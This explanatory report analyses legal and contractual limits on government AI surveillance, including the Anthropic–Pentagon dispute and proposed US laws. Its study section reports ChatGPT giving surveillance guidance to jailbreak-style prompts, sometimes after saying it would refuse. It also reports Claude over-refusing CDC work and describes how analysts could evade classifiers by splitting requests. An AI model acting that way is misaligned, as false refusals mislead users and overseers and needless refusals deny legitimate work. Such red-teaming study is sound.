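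These bans do not cover most of the analysis in the protester's case. They prohibit a model that guesses her politics from her face but not one that guesses them from her forum posts, although data protection law still applies. The ban on predicting crime covers only systems that rely "solely" on a profile, so a police force could argue that adding one relevant fact takes its system outside the ban.

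The Act allows other police systems under conditions. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools will regularly count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as keeping logs and providing for human oversight. Those duties were to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as policing. The 2024 text already gave public authorities until 2030 to make older systems comply.

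The largest gap is national security. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company operates it. An intelligence service could therefore run an analysis that the Act would forbid the police to run. The Convention would still apply, but it has no list of banned practices, so a court would have to decide what is proportionate. Britain is outside the AI Act, and Privacy International says that when the British government does regulate AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

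### Rules that police computers could not follow

The Hesse case suggests that practice can fall far short of these rules. German law requires police to label data with the purpose for which it was collected, because software cannot apply purpose limitation without that information. At the hearing in December 2022, all sides agreed that the police were not labelling data. Labelling was not possible in the case-file system.

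When asked how it ensured that a case record was relevant enough to reuse, Hesse's interior ministry replied that one could never rule out that a record might help prevent a serious crime. In its view, nobody in the files was "uninvolved", because a person became involved once the police had written something down about them. On that reading, purpose limitation hardly restricts reuse, and the police could analyse the record of someone who reported a stolen bicycle along with those of suspects.

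Elsewhere, authorities began using automated analysis before there was a law to govern it. Bavarian police ran their version of Gotham for at least a year without any legal basis, according to GFF. Germany's intelligence services have been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years, and the think tank interface says legislators still have not set specific rules for it.

Court rulings have changed the text of these laws more reliably than they have stopped the use of the software. Hesse bought Gotham in 2017, lost in court in 2023, and was defending its amended law in 2026. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) again criticised vague provisions that leave the methods of analysis open in their statement to the court on that law, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*. Still, the German complainants obtained a ruling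 on the analysis itself, and the public learned through the case how many officers used the software and on whose records.

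## Can AI companies limit government surveillance by contract?

A company can sell a model on condition that the buyer does not use it for mass surveillance. Anthropic sold Claude to the US military on that condition until early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that the company drop it and excluded Anthropic from defence work for refusing. Other companies accepted looser terms. The wording of these contracts substantially affects what an agency may do, but a supplier often cannot see whether the agency complies.

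### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

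That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

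In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

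According to Zeale, Michael defended the Pentagon's demand on X by writing that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. He gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant. He refused the demand but offered to help the military move to another supplier. He also said that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

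On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

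The complaint about phone calls is reasonable for combat, because no commander wants to call a supplier while under fire. It is much less persuasive for surveillance, because profiling a large population is rarely so urgent that an agency cannot agree on terms first.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, after the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. She also found that the statute gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic,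 as the company had argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

The other statute, passed in 2018, is broader. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under it, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions in detail. The majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the military could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

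The rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes, but they are hard to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. The California judge thought it was retaliating for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was responding to the refusal of a contract term. Even the California judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so neither ruling gives a company a right to keep a surveillance ban in its contract if the government no longer wants the ban.

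For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

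### What OpenAI accepted and then amended

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, hours after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand. OpenAI published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". For intelligence work, it required compliance with the Fourth Amendment and a list of existing laws and orders, and it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".

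The words "unconstrained" and "private" in that last phrase left a great deal of room for interpretation. Monitoring under almost any internal rule is arguably not "unconstrained", and officials who think data on open sale is like a newspaper would not call it "private". SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the wording did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers.

After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses to their deal on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new text bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring through "commercially acquired" personal information, a substantial concession because the government otherwise maintains that buying data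 is not surveillance.

But Tech Policy Press warned that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could badly weaken the clauses. An analyst looking for a foreign agent's contacts could have a model analyse the movements of every phone in Washington. This would include hundreds of thousands of Americans, but the analyst could say that none of them was the intended subject. Foreign intelligence agencies already describe their collection of Americans' emails this way.

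OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This could matter more than the contract's wording, since it should also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has paid for phone location data. But it would not exclude Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, and it does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised more questions about what it was willing to do for the government.

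According to OpenAI, the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. That would be a valuable protection, but the extracts do not clearly show it. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but cite the surveillance statutes only by name and year of enactment. A government lawyer could argue that such a citation includes later amendments.

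### Eight companies and "lawful operational use"

Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 of its employees urged it to refuse, according to The Next Web. One clause reportedly provides that nobody should use the system for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, an agency could satisfy it by having an analyst supervise the surveillance.

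9to5Google reported that the agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. These details are less certain than OpenAI's because, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* noted, the full contract is classified.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use", while Oracle (2026) wrote "lawful use" in its announcement.

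To compare these terms, suppose a Pentagon analyst wants a model to search location data bought from a broker, pick out the phones at the protest in the state capital, and profile their owners. Suppose also that the department's lawyers have approved the purchase and found a foreign link that brings the protest within the military's remit. Writing in Just Security, Patel fears that the government could find such a link, because the administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations and could investigate Americans with even a remote connection to them.

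| Terms | May the analyst profile the protesters? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No, as Anthropic understands it, though the Pentagon could deny that using bought data is surveillance |
| "Any lawful use" | Yes |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably, if bought data is not "private" or internal rules count as a constraint |
| OpenAI, 2 March | No, if the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans |
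| Google, as reported | Perhaps, if a person oversees the work, and Google could not veto it |
| "Lawful operational use" | Yes, unless the company's own contract adds a limit |

If the contract allows "any lawful use", the answer depends entirely on the lawyers' two conclusions. OpenAI's amended text is the only published wording that would stop the analyst even if the lawyers were right about the purchase.

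All of these terms cover only the Pentagon, so they would not restrict ICE or CBP.

### Should a supplier set the limit?

The first argument for company limits is Amodei's point about the law. No court appears to have ruled directly on purchases of location data, and the rules on searching intercepted messages are written for an analyst who types a name. Courts may take years to respond to a new capability, but a supplier can do so in weeks. Companies may also decline work they think is wrong, as a printing firm may turn down a pamphlet. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was also free to choose another contractor.

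Hegseth objected on democratic grounds, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". His argument has force well beyond this dispute, since a rule that lets one company withhold its model because it considers surveillance law out of date would also let another do so because it dislikes tax audits.

But a company that refuses to sell a tool does not forbid the government to act. Officials can buy another model, build one or do the work by hand. Congress had also not authorised the mass profiling of bought data, and the Pentagon was asking suppliers to treat Congress's silence as permission. This reply would be weaker if only two or three companies could do the job and all of them refused, because their contract terms would then restrict the government much as a law would.

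Elected governments have misused the military for domestic surveillance before. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme called CONUS Intel ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists, Patel writes in Just Security. A department with language models would need far fewer people for this work, so there would be fewer who might object. That makes its assurance that it would never conduct such surveillance a weak substitute for a binding rule.

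Another complaint, which is largely right, is that companies answer only to their owners. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could have given up the other two without asking anyone outside the company. Its ban also leaves foreigners unprotected, and Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Company limits are therefore no substitute for law, but this is hardly a reason to forbid them. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown made a similar point after the March amendment, writing that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

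Critics of company limits also say that a refusal achieves nothing because a rival will supply the tool. In this case a rival did so within hours, and eight companies had signed within nine weeks. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, a risk few other suppliers will want to take.

Yet OpenAI had added a clause about bought data by 2 March, after Amodei made the subject a public issue on 26 February. OpenAI describes the amendment as clarifying principles that both sides already held, and public criticism of its first text was probably the more immediate cause. Still, critics would have had a harder time spotting the gap in that text if no company had refused to sign.

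### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A contract limit is useful only if somebody notices a breach. The California judge found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military and could not see officials' prompts. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. Once the military had installed a model, the company could not alter it or shut it down.

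These facts helped Anthropic in California because a company that cannot access its model would have difficulty sabotaging it. They also meant that the ban on mass surveillance depended on the Pentagon's honesty. If an analyst had used Claude to profile the protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor's remark.

OpenAI says its arrangement is more enforceable. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company controls. OpenAI can update its classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. Some of its engineers have security clearances and work alongside officials. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

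This design is better on paper, but a classifier would have trouble with the protest example. A request to list the phones that visited a square looks much the same whether the square is in Tehran or Ohio, and coordinates alone do not show who owns a phone or where the agency got the data. An analyst can also divide the job into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about the context, but if they disagreed with the answer, secrecy rules would limit what they could tell the public.

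The D.C. Circuit's decision makes active enforcement riskier too. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". OpenAI has more technical control over its system than Anthropic had, and the same reasoning could apply if it blocked a request that the Pentagon considered within the contract. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

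That passage also suggests that the department's own lawyers initially decide what "lawful" means, and they may be relying on classified opinions that the supplier has never read. A company could dispute their reading, but it would be suing an important customer. The protester could not normally enforce the contract, because she is not a party to it and would not know that anyone had used the model on her.

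### Models without a supplier

Contract terms matter least for models that anyone can download. Once an agency has such a model on its own computers, the developer cannot see the prompts, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. A licence might still forbid surveillance, but the developer would have even less chance than Anthropic of discovering a breach. Reflection, one of the companies in the May agreements, makes open-source models, according to DW. Open models were among the best in Wen and Li's identification experiment.

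The agency would still need computers, data and people to operate the system. A cloud company could attach conditions to its services, but an agency with its own data centre could avoid those conditions as well.

### When the model itself refuses

Developers can also train a model to refuse surveillance requests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how well this works in the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The study used 110 prompts in seven categories, including profiling individuals, planning surveillance equipment, and disinformation and censorship. Half were plain requests, and half were phrased to get around the model's safeguards. A person reviewed every answer.

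ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones (73%). Sometimes it said it would refuse and then supplied the material anyway, so counting only refusals would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

The study covered one chatbot, and its prompts were not a representative sample of what people ask, so these figures do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain adjusted the prompts after a pilot and kept adversarial strategies that had worked, which probably raised the second figure. The two halves also described different tasks, so the gap between 60% and 73% does not measure the effect of the phrasing. Some of the requests, such as setting up face recognition across several cameras, could have come from an engineer with a legitimate job.

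A model has little way of telling from a prompt whether an official's work is lawful, which complicates any attempt to make models refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, whose work can look dangerous out of context. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Officials with lawful work will keep asking for models that refuse less.

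Refusals are most useful when the company can see who is asking. Hussain notes that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for human rights protests. OpenAI could trace a pattern across those accounts because they were using its public service, whereas Anthropic could not see any prompts on the military's networks.

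## What new safeguards are proposed, and what would each change?

Bills before Congress would restrict how agencies buy data and search intercepted messages, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. They would protect the protester's phone log and her emails to Berlin much better than current law does. They would do little to protect her forum posts and court file, which agencies can get without paying a broker or intercepting anything. The clearest attempt to restrict AI analysis itself applies only to the Pentagon.

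The most detailed proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill that Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced in March. It would renew Section 702, the lapsed law on intercepting foreigners' messages, until April 2030. Mike Lee, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, lead the Senate version. Lee wants warrant requirements and penalties "in exchange for reauthorizing Section 702", according to his office's *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*. The House bill went to committee on 12 March, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative database, listed no later action as of June.

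### What a purchase ban would cover

In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a ban on data purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but it never became law. The reform act includes a version of the ban, under which a federal law enforcement agency could not give a private organisation "anything of value" for personal data about an American or anyone else in the United States. Data would count as personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual or a household's device, so the ban would still cover the phone log if advertising IDs replaced the names.

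No official could approve a purchase. An agency that wanted the log would need a legal order to get it, though it could still reimburse the company's costs. Other exceptions cover background checks with written consent, rewards for whistleblowers, and large datasets from which an agency cannot reasonably remove Americans. For those datasets, the agency would have to delete what it could and design its searches to exclude Americans.

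The ban has stronger remedies than most privacy law. Agencies could not use unlawfully bought data, or evidence derived from it, in any investigation, trial or hearing, including immigration proceedings, where courts rarely exclude evidence. But defendants would still have to find out about the purchase, which is difficult when investigators hide it by obtaining the same evidence another way.

The bill's effect on license plate reads is less certain. It appears to forbid purchases like ICE's subscription to Thomson Reuters' plate data, but the government could invoke an exemption for data that people have "voluntarily made available to the general public". The exemption excludes location information, but the bill defines that as information derived from a radio signal, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026). Plate readers take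 photographs, so their data may not count as location information.

The bill would also stop federal police from using personal data that another government body bought in a way that federal police are not allowed to. A town that pays Flock for license plate reads is arguably buying data from a company. If so, ICE could not search the town's records. The town's own police could keep buying and using the data, but they would have to publish yearly figures on what they bought.

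The public-data exemption is a bigger problem for the forum posts, because it covers anything a seller derives solely from material people published themselves. A broker could use a model to work out the protester's name and politics from her posts, then sell the profile to ICE with sworn statements about where the material came from. ICE could also collect the posts for free and run the model itself, since the ban applies only to data an agency pays for.

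The ban also doesn't cover her court file, because the bill's definition of personal data excludes anything lawfully available in government records. It doesn't affect her tax return either, because the government already has it. Even if a purchase ban worked perfectly, an agency could still combine three of her five records, if other laws let it have them.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supports the bill, notes that police would need a warrant to get location data by any route, but that a provider could still choose to hand over other kinds of data. The warrant rules for browsing histories and chatbot logs would apply only when the government compels disclosure, so a company hoping for a federal contract might share them voluntarily.

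Moran (2026), in *Using the Current FISA Reauthorization Debate to Close the Data Broker Loophole*, proposes pairing a purchase ban with "relational data governance" of mass surveillance programmes. The general idea is that one person's data often reveals things about others, so individual consent is a poor basis for the rules. For example, someone who posts about driving to a protest with a friend discloses the friend's attendance as well as their own.

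In 2025 Montana went further than Congress and became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying sensitive electronic data, such as precise location, as a way around court approval. Agencies can still get the data with a warrant, an investigative subpoena or the person's consent. The law would stop a Montana sheriff from buying the phone log, but it does not bind ICE or the FBI.

### A warrant to read the answer

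The reform act would also require a warrant to read Americans' messages in the Section 702 databases. Such a requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal*.

An FBI agent could still search for the protester's name, but could not open the resulting messages unless she was already the subject of a warrant or a foreign intelligence surveillance order, she consented, or somebody faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Agents could also read messages to defend against a cyberattack. They would have to explain any emergency or cybersecurity access to the surveillance court and Congress within 14 days. The rule would protect Americans and anyone else in the United States, including many people whom the Privacy Act leaves out.

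The proposed warrant rule would also cover searches that name nobody, if "a significant purpose" of the search is to retrieve information about people in the United States. An analyst who asked a model who was organising a protest in Ohio could not read the resulting messages without a warrant. A judge could not easily authorise the search beforehand, because a warrant has to concern someone and the analyst doesn't yet know whom. An analyst who asked about Russian influence on American protests could argue that the information about Americans was incidental, and the dispute would then be over what counts as "significant".

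Officials would have to log every search term, along with the date, the reason and the person responsible. If software ran the search or opened the results, the agency would have to attribute the action to the employee who caused it. This would make it harder to argue that nobody read the messages because only a machine did. But the bill defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve information, so an agency that had a model summarise every message on arrival could argue that it had made no query.

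The deletion rule has a similar weakness. Agencies would have to destroy unreviewed messages after five years unless they were needed in a legal proceeding. This would remove the current waiver for material of intelligence value. But the rule would not cover messages that an agency had already assessed as containing foreign intelligence, so an agency that used a model to assess messages could keep many of them by setting a loose standard.

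A warrant requirement would still help even though the FBI has tightened its own approvals, because an outside judge is most useful when the agency has an interest in the person it is looking up. Just Security's *The Year of Section 702 Reform, Part IV* pointed out that even 98% compliance would leave 4,000 improper searches if the FBI ran 200,000 a year. At the 7,413 searches the FBI counted in 2025, the same rate would leave about 150, which is a real improvement. But the improper searches that continued after the FBI changed its procedures included ones for a US senator and for a state judge who had reported a police chief, and even a few searches like those can do serious damage.

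### Rebuilding the Privacy Act

Neither change would do much to stop agencies from merging their own files. In February 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a plan to rewrite the Privacy Act of 1974. Her office's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026) presents the plan as a response to the government combining face scans and social media monitoring with tax, Social Security and health records.

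The plan would replace the Privacy Act's broad exceptions for "routine use" and for staff who need a record for their work with narrower, standard ones, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act*. It would also recognise non-financial harm and let judges order agencies to stop violating the Act. Under those rules, the pilot whose HIV status emerged when two agencies compared files could have claimed damages for his distress. EPIC also wants Congress to limit the disclosure exceptions.

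Narrower exceptions would cause some inconvenience, because agencies share records for many routine and useful reasons, such as checking that a pensioner is still alive, and each would need a place in the new list. The plan would limit this by reserving stricter consent rules for high-risk processing. That seems right, but its effect would depend on who decides what is high-risk. An immigration agency would probably classify an address search as clerical, as DHS did with the AI in its ELITE app.

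A second problem is that the Act applies mainly to files from which officials retrieve records by name. A 2021 proposal described in Lawfare would replace this test with "agency activity affecting privacy", which would group systems by what an agency does with them instead of how it files them. An archive of forum posts that staff query through a language model would easily fit this definition. The proposal would also make officials disclose more about their use of private databases.

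Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues for wider coverage and for independent oversight to enforce these safeguards. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the main watchdog for Section 702, has been "gutted" and cannot issue new oversight reports, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). If a president can disable an overseer by leaving it without members, a law that relies on one also needs to let individuals seek remedies in court.

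The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes a different remedy in *A 21st Century Privacy Act*. Agencies and companies would have to delete unlawfully obtained data and any systems built with it, so they could not keep benefiting from it. This would work well for a risk-scoring model trained on tax records. It would work less well if an agency briefly used a general-purpose model to analyze the records, because that use would not change the model. The agency would instead need to delete the summaries, lists and scores the model produced, along with any copies it had sent elsewhere.

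### Limits on the analysis itself

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target anyone in the country unless it could state a legal reason specific to that person, "regardless of the origin of the data used". The bill is unusual because it covers data from any source, including bought phone logs, public posts, court files and records from other agencies. The Pentagon therefore could not defend a profile by showing that it had obtained every record lawfully.

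The bill would seem to forbid screening a million people to find 100 targets, as in the earlier example, because the Pentagon would have an individual reason to profile very few of them. The defence secretary could waive the bill's rules on autonomous weapons but not this limit. OpenAI's amended contract prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, and the company could agree to change it.

The bill's enforcement is weak, though. It does not require a judge's approval, so the Pentagon's lawyers would first decide what counts as a legal basis. It creates no right to sue and does not keep illegally gathered evidence out of court. A second sentence forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, so officials could avoid the ban by citing another purpose, much as they can under the rules on intelligence agencies' purchases. Because the bill covers only the Pentagon,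 ICE could go on profiling the protesters.

BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon has answered such concerns by saying its guidelines already prohibit AI mass surveillance. If so, a statute should add little burden. A better objection is that the wording may be too broad. The Pentagon has good reason to monitor its own networks for spies and intruders with software, which means monitoring employees in the United States whom it does not individually suspect. Congress could fix this with an exception for an agency's own systems.

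Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a related bill in June. It would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve high-consequence uses of AI, including domestic surveillance, and to notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. NOTUS also says the bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, which is hard to reconcile with a rule for approving such uses. A defender of the proposal quoted by Responsible Statecraft said it was "misleading" to suggest that the bill would prohibit the military's use of AI. The approval rule alone would mainly create a record of who was responsible, which is useful but much weaker than a ban.

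Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her limits on the Pentagon's AI to be in the main text of the annual defence bill. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The two chambers were negotiating the final bill in mid-November, and supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach its renewal to the same bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal without a proper debate. Congress could therefore restrict the Pentagon's AI and renew warrantless searches of Americans' messages in a single vote.

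Neither senator proposes that a judge decide in advance whether an agency may draw inferences about a whole population. The closest American proposals concern "reverse searches", which start from a place, a picture or a pattern of behaviour and work back to a person. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* describes model legislation that would require police to get fresh approval at each stage, use such searches only for serious felonies, and delete unlawfully collected data.

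These rules would have let the police look for the credit union robber in *Chatrie*, but officers would have had to return to a judge before narrowing the search from 19 phones to nine, and again before narrowing it from nine to three. The rules would have barred a search for everyone at a lawful protest, since there was no felony to investigate. German law already comes close to this for police databases, requiring an identifiable danger for the most intrusive analysis.

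The White House has instead asked Congress to override state AI laws, in a four-page legislative framework from March 2026 that does not mention the Fourth Amendment. The Regulatory Review warns that states which have restricted geofence warrants or paused face recognition could lose those protections and get nothing in return. The losses would depend on Congress's wording. Montana's ban on data purchases, for example, might survive because it does not mention AI.

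### Deletion, logs and notice

Some safeguards, such as limits on how long police can keep data, apply whatever the purpose of a search. New Hampshire requires police to delete most licence plate readings within three minutes, which is long enough to check a plate against a list of stolen cars. Virginia set a limit of 21 days in 2025. Norfolk's cameras recorded Lee Schmidt about four times a day, so officers looking him up under that limit would find about 80 readings.

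Short retention periods can deprive police of evidence. In *Chatrie*, the police applied for their warrant more than three weeks after the robbery, so a 21-day limit on Google's records would have left them nothing to find. Legislators have to decide how many such cases they would accept to avoid keeping a record of everybody. A deletion rule also needs to cover copies, because a plate read that ICE downloads on the second day could otherwise outlast the original by years. Even a 21-day limit would give officials plenty of time to look up who drove to the capital that Saturday, including the protester.

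City councils can also stop collecting license plate data. More than 150 places have suspended or ended contracts with Flock, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Is the Surveillance Reckoning Finally Here?* (2026). But the same article estimates that the country has 120,000 to 140,000 plate readers, over four-fifths of them run by Flock, and notes that Lowe's and Home Depot have their own cameras. A driver from a town without cameras can still be photographed in the next town or at a store.

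Logs help investigators find abuse afterwards, as they did when an inspector general counted CBP's location queries, but they do little unless someone independent reads them. A tamper-evident log makes it harder for an agency to secretly edit the record before investigators see it. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks every later code. An outside inspector who holds a recent code can then detect the change. For AI, a useful log would include the question, the documents the model opened and the answer it gave. The reform act requires logs to record the search terms and the reason for the search, but does not require them to be tamper-evident.

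To complain, people also need to know that they were surveilled. A bill announced in February 2026 by the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden (2026) would require the government to notify people whose emails, location or browsing records it obtained. Courts now typically seal orders for such records indefinitely, even if nobody is ever charged. But the bill covers only court-ordered surveillance, which is the most closely supervised kind. The protester would not be told if an agency bought her phone log or had a model read her posts, because neither requires a court order.

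| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Remedy | Which of the five records it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchase ban | Paying a company for personal data | Nobody may approve a purchase | Deletion, no use in any proceeding | Phone log, perhaps plate reads |
| Warrant for Section 702 results | Reading messages found by a search about people in the US | A judge, except in emergencies | No use in any proceeding | None, but it protects the emails to Berlin |
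| Trahan's Privacy Act plan | A federal agency using or sharing a record | The agency, under narrower exceptions | Claims for distress, court orders | Tax return, and perhaps federal copies of the rest |
| AI Guardrails Act | Pentagon use of AI to profile people in the US | The Pentagon | None stated | All five, but only from the Pentagon |
| Staged reverse-search warrants | Searching from a place or pattern to a person | A judge at each stage | Deletion | Phone log, if police demand it |
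| Short retention | The deadline passes | Nobody, deletion is automatic | Depends on the state | Older plate reads |

### Objection: everyone else could still buy it

The Biden administration opposed the 2024 purchase ban when the House debated it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. On this view, a ban would leave Americans just as exposed, and their own government would be the only major buyer barred from the data. For example, an American analyst might be unable to see which soldiers' phones a foreign service could track with commercial data, and so could not warn those soldiers.

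A narrow exception could address the last point by letting agencies buy samples to test how exposed their own staff are. The rest of the argument is weaker than it was, because a 2024 federal law forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea or to companies they control. Brokers resell data through long chains, so some of it surely still reaches those countries, but that is a reason to enforce the law against brokers. The Chinese government might also try to blackmail the protester with her data, but unlike the US government, it cannot put her on an American watchlist or send officers to her home.

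### Objection: there is no suspect yet

A judge can issue a warrant only on probable cause, and investigators often want data because they do not have probable cause yet. For example, a foreign service might report that an unknown American has been in touch with a bomb-maker. If the evidence needed for a warrant is in the American's messages, an agent cannot get the warrant to read them. Agents may also look up victims, such as a company under attack by foreign hackers. The company is not suspected of anything, so no warrant could describe it as a suspect.

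The reform act answers the part about victims, because agents could read messages with the victim's consent or to defend against a cyberattack. It partly answers the other part too. The agent could still run the search, and the bill withholds only the contents of messages and other information that police would need a warrant to demand. Under *Smith v. Maryland*, that does not generally include the numbers someone has dialled. The agent could therefore see that a particular American had called the bomb-maker's number 14 times and take that fact to a judge. (Another part of the bill would tighten the rules on such records when federal police demand them from companies, which might narrow this route.)

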